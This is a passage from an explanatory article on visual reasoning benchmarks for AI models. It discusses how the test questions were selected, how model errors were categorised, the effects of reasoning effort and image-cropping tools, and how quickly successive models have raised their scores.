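No filter model removed the questions that models find easy, so this gap of almost 40 points is better evidence of a real difference than a low score on a set built from mistakes. However, the selection favours people, because reviewers dropped every question they disagreed on, just as ImageNet-A's filter dropped every picture that ResNet-50 recognised. The human score would be lower on the full set of 3,466.

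Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. About 53% were errors about something visible, such as a person's role or the direction an object was facing, 41% were about something the picture only implied, and 5% were errors in logic. When at least five models failed a question, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Models from different companies therefore share many weaknesses, as the early classifiers did on ImageNet-A.

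More reasoning usually raised the overall score, but not steadily. On questions about what had happened before a picture was taken, GPT-6-Astra's accuracy fell from 64% to 50% when the researchers raised its reasoning from "high" to the next level. Tools that let a model crop images and inspect them again were more useful. On a subset of 388 questions, they raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3%, though it took a median of 72 steps per question. GPT-6-Astra had the best result with tools, 59.3%. Across four combinations of model and tools, total failures fell from 944 to 759. But zooming in on a flat picture does not restore the missing depth, and the number of failures caused by mistaking overlap in the picture for closeness in space barely changed, from 102 to 101.

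### How quickly models overtake new tests

According to *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 review of AI, models now master within months some tests meant to last for years. The visual tests partly fit this pattern. Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds for Humanity's First Exam in May and June 2026, and by November the best models answered correctly on at least 96% of single tries. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over those six months.

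Scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense are lower but have risen quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. After the paper appeared, Scale Labs listed Gemini-4-Argon at 55.4%, ahead of GPT-6-Astra by well under the margin of error. If scores keep rising at this rate, models could come close to the human level within a year or two, but progress on questions about depth may be slower.

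A new set of failures therefore reflects only the models that existed when researchers collected it. The rule used to select those failures may remain informative for longer. ImageNet-A's designers could require failure at every attempt and still fill their set, while Kelly and colleagues accepted a single failure. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the looser rule suggests that easy questions that reliably defeat the best models have become harder to find. Counting many similar objects is an exception.

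Google is looking for replacements. A public contest, open until December 15, 2026, invites people to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. Scores on a refreshed exam would probably drop at first even if the models had not changed, because the old questions were selected against earlier models.
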